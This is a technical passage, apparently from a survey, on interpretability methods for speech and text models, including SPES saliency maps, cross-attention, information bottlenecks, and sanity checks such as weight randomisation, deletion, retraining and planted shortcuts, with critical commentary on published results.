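The difference score ranks mask A higher, although mask A leaves the ratio between the genders unchanged. This happens because the score subtracts probabilities. Subtracting their logarithms would also give mask A a score of zero. The relative score, however, stays near zero when the target is much more probable than the alternative, even if the ratio changes a lot. If the ratio falls from 10,000 to 1,000, the score is only 0.0009.

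On English-to-French translation, maps made with the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary SPES maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. When Conti and colleagues removed the 2% of cells with the highest difference scores, the model produced one of the two forms of the word in fewer than 20% of cases, so the map had marked what the model needed to translate the word at all. When they removed the 20% with the highest relative scores, the model still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases.

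Among the feminine words that the model still translated, removing the top 5% of cells under the relative score switched more than 70% to the masculine. For masculine words, the switch rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine is the model's default, so masculine words may have no cue to remove. Such a default would also make the 70% less impressive, because losing almost any information about the voice could push a feminine word towards the masculine.

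Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, applied the method to Spanish, French and Italian. Occluding between 1% and 20% of the most salient cells flipped the predicted gender in 37 to 47% of examples, depending on the model and language. They analysed only these examples, because these were the ones where they had shown that the cells affect the choice. The restriction makes sense, but it means that the conclusions leave out more than half of the examples. Occluding the same amount at random would be a useful control, since an example gets another chance to flip each time more cells are occluded.

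In the more accurate of the two models studied, the maps highlighted first-person pronouns such as "I", which the model seemed to use to connect the gendered word with the speaker. The first and second formants mattered more than pitch, which earlier work had assumed was the cue. Word-by-word frequencies in the training data don't explain the model's choices, since 173 of its 197 feminine predictions in Spanish used the form that was rarer in training. It matters which vocal cues a model uses because they can harm speakers whose voices don't fit the patterns it has learned.

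### Cross-attention as a cheaper map

SPES takes a lot of computation. On one graphics card, mapping 1,130 English recordings, about three hours of speech, took about 27 hours with a recogniser of 125 million parameters, or 86 seconds per recording. With a model of 878 million parameters, it took six to eight days. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) report these times in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* and ask whether cross-attention could replace the maps. Cross-attention is the set of weights the decoder uses to read the encoder's output vectors, and these models produce one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio. A model already computes these weights when it transcribes speech, which took about 2.5 minutes for the smallest model.

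Papi and colleagues reduced each SPES map to a single score per time step and correlated these scores with the attention weights. For the smallest model, the correlation was 0.11 in the first decoder layer and 0.59 in the last. No single attention head exceeded 0.52, so averaging the heads helps. For larger models that also translate, the average over all layers had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63.

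They describe these figures as the percentage of input relevance that attention accounts for, hence the "half" in the title, but the figures are correlations, which don't measure shares. A correlation of 0.6 means the two maps have 36% of their variance in common. SPES is also an imperfect reference, so some of the disagreement could come from its errors.

Part of the mismatch between saliency and attention arises because the encoder mixes information between time steps. When Papi and colleagues masked the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram, the correlation with attention rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Attention therefore doesn't fully explain how the model uses even these vectors, which is consistent with the earlier results on text.

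In a deletion test, attention scored 41.2, the SPES map reduced to time scored 52.9, and the full SPES map scored 91.3. The first two scores are comparable and favour SPES. The third isn't comparable with them, because the time-only test removes whole frames, while the full-map test removes individual time-frequency cells. If removing a tenth of the frames destroys about a tenth of the words, the score is near 50 even with a good ranking, whereas removing a tenth of the cells can damage every word at once. Cross-attention from the last few layers is still a reasonable way to find roughly when a word occurs, but it contains no information about frequency.

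Ranjan and colleagues try to improve attention maps by giving more weight to focused heads. Their method, LEAF-X, measures how widely each head spreads its attention over $T$ frames with the entropy $H$, and weights the head by

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\ln T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting. With 1,000 frames and $\tau = 1$, a head that divides its attention evenly over 10 frames gets a weight of 0.67, and one that divides it over 500 gets 0.10. LEAF-X then combines the layers by attention rollout. It can also multiply the attention by the gradient of the token's log-probability, and weight each layer by how much the prediction suffers without that layer's attention to the audio.

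A head can be focused without being informative. Models often put much of their attention on the first or last position regardless of content, and a head that always puts all its attention on one of these positions has zero entropy and gets the full weight of 1. The gradient step may partly correct this weighting.

These results are for the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Ranjan and colleagues count lower values as better for deletion and higher values as better for the other two measures. SaCo is another method that combines attention with gradients.

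| Method | Deletion | Overlap with the word's time span | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LEAF-X without entropy weights | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Ranjan and colleagues claim a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but on this deletion measure the lead over SaCo is 12%. The difference of 0.06 is also within their estimated run-to-run variation of 0.03 to 0.07. The gain in stability is clearer. They didn't compare LEAF-X with SPES, so it isn't yet known how much accuracy LEAF-X loses in exchange for its speed. The direction of their deletion measure is worth checking in the code before reusing it, because they define it through the drop in log-probability, where a larger drop would normally be better.

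Raw attention did worse in a test with listeners. *XSQ-AST* (Heritage, Resti and colleagues, 2026) explains a transformer that rates the quality of synthetic speech. It adapts Grad-CAM by using the last transformer layer in place of a convolutional one and the quality score in place of a class score. Forty people marked the faults they heard in 30 samples, hand-picked because their faults were confined to short stretches. The median correlation with the listeners' marks was 0.44 for attention rollout, 0.40 for Grad-CAM and −0.02 for raw attention.

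No method was best for every kind of fault. For unnatural tone colour, attention flow, a method related to rollout, scored 0.73 and Grad-CAM scored 0.09. For loudness, Grad-CAM scored 0.63 and attention flow 0.26. With 30 samples, some of these differences may be due to chance. A map that agrees with listeners is plausible, but the model may not have used what they heard.

### Separating the wording from the voice

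"I'm so happy" conveys an emotion through its words, but "I'm fine" can express almost any emotion, depending on the tone. A map that highlights "fine" doesn't show whether a model used the word or the voice. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, separate the two with information bottlenecks. They leave the speech encoder unchanged and train small networks on its output in two stages:

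1. **Extract the wording.** A bottleneck compresses each frame's vector into a short, noisy code, from which a decoder must transcribe the recording. The loss adds up all possible alignments between frames and characters, so it needs no timings. An information penalty removes whatever transcription doesn't need, including most of the voice.
2. **Extract the rest.** A second bottleneck compresses the same vectors for a target task, such as recognising emotions. The classifier also receives the frozen codes from the first stage. Repeating the wording in the second code would cost information without helping, so this code should contain only what the voice adds.

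For the speech encoder HuBERT, the word error rate fell from 45% with the original vectors to 41% with the codes. For a version of Wav2Vec2 already fine-tuned for transcription, the error rate rose from 6% to 12%, so the compression lost some of the wording. Emotion recognition accuracy with Whisper's encoder rose from 63% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. A separate classifier predicted the speaker's gender from the textual codes no better than chance, and the acoustic codes were useless for transcription. When Mohebbi and colleagues removed the information penalty, the two codes overlapped.

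An attention layer scores the frames and combines their codes into one vector for the whole recording. It was chosen over a plain average so that its weights could identify the key frames. Each frame has two codes, so the user can also tell whether a frame contributed wording or voice.

These weights have the usual limits of attention, and the encoder has mixed the frames before they reach the bottleneck, so a high weight may reflect sound from elsewhere. The information penalty offers a second score that is closer to IBA's. If a frame's code has means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$, its cost in nats is

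$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A frame whose code is pure noise, with means of 0 and variances of 1, has a KL divergence of zero. A single dimension with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 adds 2.3 nats. The divergence gives an upper estimate of how much information a code carries on average, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used that information. Both scores describe the new classifier, not an existing recogniser or assistant built on the same encoder.

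### Diffuse maps, text-only tokens and false sounds

Some SPES maps scatter weak highlights over the whole recording. To find which tokens produce these maps, Fucci and colleagues measured how concentrated the maps were for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Full words mostly had concentrated maps. The five tokens with the most diffuse maps included punctuation marks, the end-of-sentence marker and "years". A recogniser can often predict these tokens from the text it has already written, since "years" tends to follow a number and the end-of-sentence marker follows a full stop. A diffuse map is correct in these cases because the prediction depends little on the audio.

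SPES's rescaling can hide such cases. It standardises the speech map and the text map separately before putting them on a common scale, which removes the difference in their overall strength. If masking the sound changes the prediction by at most 0.001 nats and masking the text changes it by 2, both maps still have the same spread after standardisation. Their peaks also depend on their size. In a text map of ten earlier tokens, no token can be more than three standard deviations above the map's average, but in a speech map of 80,000 cells, one cell can be much further above it. The rescaled scores therefore can't be used to tell whether sound or text mattered more.

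Comparing the raw divergences is safer. A more direct check is to replace the encoder's output with zeros, as Conti and colleagues did to study what the decoder predicts by itself. If the probability of "years" barely changes, its spectrogram map isn't worth interpreting.

A diffuse map for an ordinary word is more likely caused by a problem with the method. SPES stops increasing the number of patches once a recording is longer than 7.5 seconds (5 for translation), so in a 30-second recording each patch covers about 64 cells instead of 16. Too few masked runs also leave random variation in the averages. Running SPES again with different random masks shows whether random variation is the cause, because real highlights should reappear in the same place.

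Masking can also add sounds that weren't in the recording. It sets values to zero, which stands for average energy, so masking a pause fills it with sound of average loudness. The closure of a "t" is such a pause, and a recogniser that receives noise there may predict a different consonant. Fucci and colleagues argue that their models can handle zeros because training also blanked parts of the spectrograms, using a technique called SpecAugment. But SpecAugment blanks whole frequency bands or stretches of time, whereas SPES blanks thousands of small areas. In their deletion test, Fucci and colleagues capped the word error rate at 100% because the models sometimes produced long passages that nobody had said.

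A quick check is to read a few transcripts of masked recordings. Missing words suggest that the mask removed evidence, while new words suggest that it added some. Recomputing the saliency map with masked regions set to the recording's quietest level instead of zero then shows which highlights depend on the replacement value.

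## Testing whether a map reflects the model

The easiest way to test a map's faithfulness is to randomise the model's weights, which requires no labels or training. A deletion test takes a few forward passes per text. Retraining on degraded data can take hundreds of training runs, and a test with a known answer usually needs specially built data. It makes sense to run the tests in this order, because a map that fails an early test is rarely worth the effort of a later one.

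### Randomise the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reinitialised image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also reinitialised single layers while keeping the others as trained. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

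The gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had random weights, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the outline stays visible whatever the gradients are.

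*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compares integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input value. On an image network, the maps with this factor kept about twice as much of their structure after randomisation as the maps without it. But on BERT with SST-2, the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero for both versions. A word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions, and with random gradients the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

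The cancellation is incomplete because a random dot product still tends to be larger in magnitude for a longer embedding, so words with long embeddings can stay prominent if the user ignores the signs. Spectrogram cells have no embedding dimensions to sum over, so gradient × input on speech is likely to have the same problem as on images, with loud cells in place of bright pixels.

To run the test on a language model:

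1. Copy the model and reinitialise the output layer, then the layers below it one at a time, until all the weights are random.
2. Recompute the map after each step for the same target token. The randomised model will prefer other tokens, and a map for a different target would change anyway.
3. Compare the signed scores by rank correlation, and count how many of the highest-scoring words stay the same.
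4. Repeat with several random initialisations.

Two maps can be similar by one measure and different by another. If one map scores three words 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and another scores them 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, their cosine similarity is 0.99 even though the ranking is reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this problem in a vision transformer for medical images. The model's built-in maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative. The top tenths of the two maps had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

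A stable map isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much BERT's maps changed when they altered the input slightly. For maps multiplied by the input, the change was 0.33 in the trained model and 0.28 after they randomised nearly all its layers, so the randomised model's maps were slightly more stable.

### Why the randomisation test can't rank methods

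*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a random number generator would pass them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for structural similarity, a measure often used to compare image maps. Structural similarity includes the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for independent noise, so noise gets almost the best possible score on the check. Gradients in ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain part of gradient saliency's good result.

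Binder and colleagues also question whether a good map has to change much. If the lower layers ignore part of an input, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful map should give that part a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Skip connections preserve even more by carrying information past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image network, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. The residual connections in transformers work the same way, so randomising a single block may change little. It helps to report the change in the outputs alongside the change in the maps.

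On photographs of apple leaves, *FedXCrop* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. The table shows how well each method's map rank-correlates with its original map as more of the network is randomized, averaged over 40 images.

| Random part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
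| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the image structure remains when the whole network is randomized, and the correlation is then only 0.26. The large drop comes when the middle blocks' weights are randomized, which suggests that the map depended on features learned there. SmoothGrad may keep more of the structure that should survive randomization simply because its maps are less noisy than other gradient maps.

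The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed a digit and a shape in each image, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A text version could join two unrelated reviews and train one classifier to predict the sentiment of the first and another to predict the sentiment of the second.

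The random network is also a useful baseline for later tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. Suppose a map ranks an adjective highest in 40% of reviews, and the same method applied to random copies of the model does so in 35%. Only the five-point difference can be due to training, even if picking words at random would find an adjective 10% of the time.

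### Delete words and compare the drops

A map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong words. The deletion test checks this on the trained model, but its result depends on how the tester removes a word. In an invented example, a BERT-like classifier gives "hardly a dull moment" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Method A ranks "hardly" highest, and method B ranks "dull" highest.

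| Change | What the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "hardly" | a dull moment | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Delete "dull" | hardly a moment | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mask "hardly" | (mask) a dull moment | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Mask "dull" | hardly a (mask) moment | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Deleting the words favours method A, and masking them favours method B. Deleting "hardly" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning. If the word is masked instead, the model can guess "never" or "hardly" from the familiar expression, so the meaning largely survives. The two tests measure different things, so neither result is wrong.

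The altered texts may also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. "Hardly a moment" is an odd film review, and a classifier fine-tuned on complete sentences may never have seen a mask while learning sentiment. Its output then partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar input. Replacing 20% of the words makes this problem worse than replacing one.

Removing random words shows how large this effect is. If masking two random words in a ten-word review lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and masking the map's top two words lowers it to 0.45, the map is barely better than a random choice. The tester should therefore report the difference from random removal. The tester should also repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, because changing the baseline token reversed the ranking of two methods in Enguehard's results.

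Strange inputs are an even bigger problem in insertion tests, like the one Ali and colleagues ran on transformers, because in the first few steps the input contains only one or two words among blanks.

Deletion and randomisation tests can also rank methods differently. Binder and colleagues covered patches of images with blurred copies, which look more natural than grey squares. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did substantially better on this test than gradient saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Under randomisation, however, guided backpropagation does worse than all three gradient methods. This may be because the decisive object in a photograph usually has a sharp outline, so a map of edges covers the right pixels without depending much on the weights. Such a map may still help a user see which pixels matter, but it won't show what changed after further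 training.

### Retrain on degraded data

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a constant, and trains a new network on the modified training images so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If the new network's accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the map found informative pixels. Many popular methods did no better than random, but certain methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the image did.

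Redundancy can mislead this test. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A faithful map highlights "superb", so the tester masks it everywhere. The new classifier learns to use "wonderful" instead, its accuracy stays the same, and the map appears to have failed. A less faithful map that highlights both words would get a better score. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the highlighted words contain, rather than how much the original classifier used them.

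Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*. Their recursive version works in rounds:

1. Train a model and compute its maps.
2. Mask a small share of the highest-scoring words in every text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and compute its maps.
4. Mask the next share according to the new maps, and repeat.

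In the example, the first round masks "superb". The second model relies on "wonderful" and its map highlights that word, so the second round masks it too, and accuracy falls. The summary score is the area between this accuracy curve and the curve for random masking.

Madsen and colleagues tested attention weights, gradient saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. Each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so they found none that a user could safely choose in advance.

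The recursive test still has weaknesses. After the first round, the maps come from new models, so the test measures how a method performs across a series of models, not whether one map of the original model is right. The positions of the masks can also reveal the label, much as VIBI's selections can, which keeps accuracy high.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Ten rounds with four methods and five random starts require 200 training runs per dataset, plus maps for every training text in each round. Ding and Koehn consider a related test for translation models impractical for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because it needs maps for a large training set. Most users cannot retrain a large language model from scratch and could at best fine-tune it on masked text.

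### Agreement as a known answer

The tests so far judge a map by its effects. A tester who knows which parts of the input should matter can check the map directly, as with the box in the noise and the LSTM arithmetic tasks. Grammar provides such cases in ordinary text. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the model's choice of a singular verb should depend on "consultant", not on "parents".

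Ding and Koehn used this to test LSTM, QRNN and transformer language models. (A QRNN is a recurrent network that computes its gates from neighbouring words by convolution.) Two of the four datasets test whether a verb agrees with its subject in number. The other two come from work on coreference, which is about whom a pronoun refers to, and test the pronoun's gender. The map passes if its highest-scoring noun matches the model's prediction. So when the model predicts the wrong number for a verb, the map should score the distracting noun above the subject.

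The table shows the share of cases each method passed. Random scores would pass about half. SmoothGrad averaged 30 noisy copies, and integrated gradients used 100 steps.

| Model and method | Number, news | Number, synthetic | Gender, documents | Gender, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
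| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, gradient × input | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

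SmoothGrad is best for the transformer on all four datasets, while integrated gradients is best for the QRNN on three of them. For the LSTM, the order depends on the dataset. Gradient × input does worse than chance for the LSTM on every dataset, although it scored almost perfectly for an LSTM doing arithmetic. On the QRNN with long documents, gradient × input scored 0.669 and SmoothGrad 0.503, which contradicts Ding and Koehn's statement that the other two methods always beat gradient × input.

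They suggest that fading gradients explain why the recurrent models did worse on the documents, which run to several hundred words. The LSTM's 0.288 fits this explanation, but the QRNN's 0.669 doesn't, since it almost equals the transformer's 0.674 with the same method.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, and Ding and Koehn call it a test of plausibility. In one sentence with the subject "fact", a transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to another singular noun. The maps pass because the test accepts any singular noun, and the model may really have used the wrong one.

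They therefore added two tests of consistency. The first swaps nouns without changing the grammar, such as "nun" and "son" for "woman" and "boy", and correlates the maps before and after. On synthetic gender sentences where the LSTM predicted a feminine pronoun, the correlation was 0.560 with SmoothGrad and 0.735 with integrated gradients, whereas SmoothGrad ranked higher in the table. The second trains a smaller model to imitate the original and compares their maps. With SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.69 for the transformer but only 0.07 to 0.45 for the LSTM, even though the smaller transformer had lost a far larger share of its parameters.

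Low consistency is hard to interpret, because the smaller model may reach the same answers in a different way. High consistency can also mean little, since a method that always highlighted the first word would score perfectly. The smaller models do show that a published ranking may carry over poorly to other models. Removing one of the QRNN's four layers raised the pass rate of integrated gradients on synthetic number agreement from 0.797 to 0.981.

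### Planted shortcuts

With natural grammar, the tester has to assume that the model uses the right noun. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) avoid this assumption in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* by adding artificial words to part of the training data and making those words determine the label, regardless of the rest of the text. A model that then correctly classifies new texts containing these words must be using them, so a faithful map should rank them highest.

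The simplest shortcut is a single planted word that indicates the label. In a harder version, the word indicates the label only if a second planted word is also present. In another, the order of two words determines the label. These harder versions are useful for testing maps of LSTMs because a planted word may act mainly through a gate, and LRP with the signal rule can miss that effect.

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of methods on BERT and LSTM classifiers. Some popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while the norm of the gradient, which many researchers had thought too crude, worked very well for BERT. Ding and Koehn, however, had found the norm much worse than the dot product on their language models. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since a planted word only needs a large score to be found, while Ding and Koehn's agreement test requires the map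 to separate two competing nouns.

Tests with planted words give the strongest evidence that a method can find what a particular model uses, but planted words are unusually easy to find. In a real review, the evidence is spread over many words, some of which cancel each other out. The test is therefore most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find a single decisive word in a copy of the user's own model, its maps of harder cases deserve little trust.

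### Scoring components instead of words

A newer comparison, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), covers methods that score the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also proposes one of the methods it compares. The comparison treats the whole input as one component, so it gives no scores for words.

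The test uses pairs of prompts with different answers. It runs the model on the first prompt, keeps the activations of the highest-scoring components, and replaces all others with those from the second prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the first answer remains, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as in the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this value plotted against how many components the test keeps. A second score, compactness, measures how often the model still prefers the first answer, with more weight on small sets of components.

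Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, learns its scores. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep, applies a soft mask based on the current scores, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer. This produces a single ranking that should work for component sets of any size. The results are averages over 12 model-task combinations on the validation data.

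| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| DBM, an older learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 |

MAttr also had a higher CPR than each of these methods on all 12 combinations in the test data. But it trains on nearly the same quantity that CPR measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that only pass a gradient backwards. CPR can exceed 1 when removing components strengthens the preference for the right answer, so a high value partly reflects finding and removing evidence against that answer. Integrated gradients with 10 steps almost matches MAttr on compactness.

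A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25, and gradient × input scored exactly that on several combinations. The number of steps mattered more than the choice between integrated gradients and AttnLRP. Increasing the steps from 5 to 10 raised the CPR by 0.48, but a further increase to 30 made no difference. The rankings of the weaker gradient methods differed from MAttr's much more on the feed-forward blocks than on the attention heads.

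The scores support using enough steps for integrated gradients before comparing it with other methods. They describe a whole task, so they don't explain individual predictions. They also don't show which method would rank words best, because scoring an attention head's activation is a different problem from scoring a word's embedding.

### From symptom to cause

Most odd-looking maps have at least two possible explanations. The last column gives the quickest way to tell them apart.

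| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The map barely changes on a randomised model | The input values dominate the map, or most of the model still works | Randomise every layer, then repeat without multiplying by the input |
| The map changes with the weights but does no better than random deletion | The map is mostly noise, or several words repeat the evidence | Average over noisy copies, then remove words with similar meanings together |
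| Deleting and masking favour different methods | The replacement hints at the missing word, or the altered text is too strange | Try a second replacement and remove random words for comparison |
| Accuracy stays high after retraining on masked data | The map is wrong, or the new model uses other words | Mask the same words in the original model |
| The start of a long text is blank | The model ignores it, or the gradient has faded | Replace the whole stretch and measure the output |
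| Integrated gradients don't add up to the change in output | There are too few steps, or the code has an error | Double the number of steps and see whether the gap shrinks |
| The highest-scoring words change with the baseline | One baseline already favours a class, or the words are close in importance | Run the model on each baseline alone |
| A bottleneck map highlights only one position | That word is enough, or its hidden vector contains the rest of the text | Move the bottleneck to the first layer |
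| A speech map is faint everywhere | The decoder predicts the token from earlier text, or there are too few masked runs | Replace the encoder's output with zeros, then repeat with new masks |
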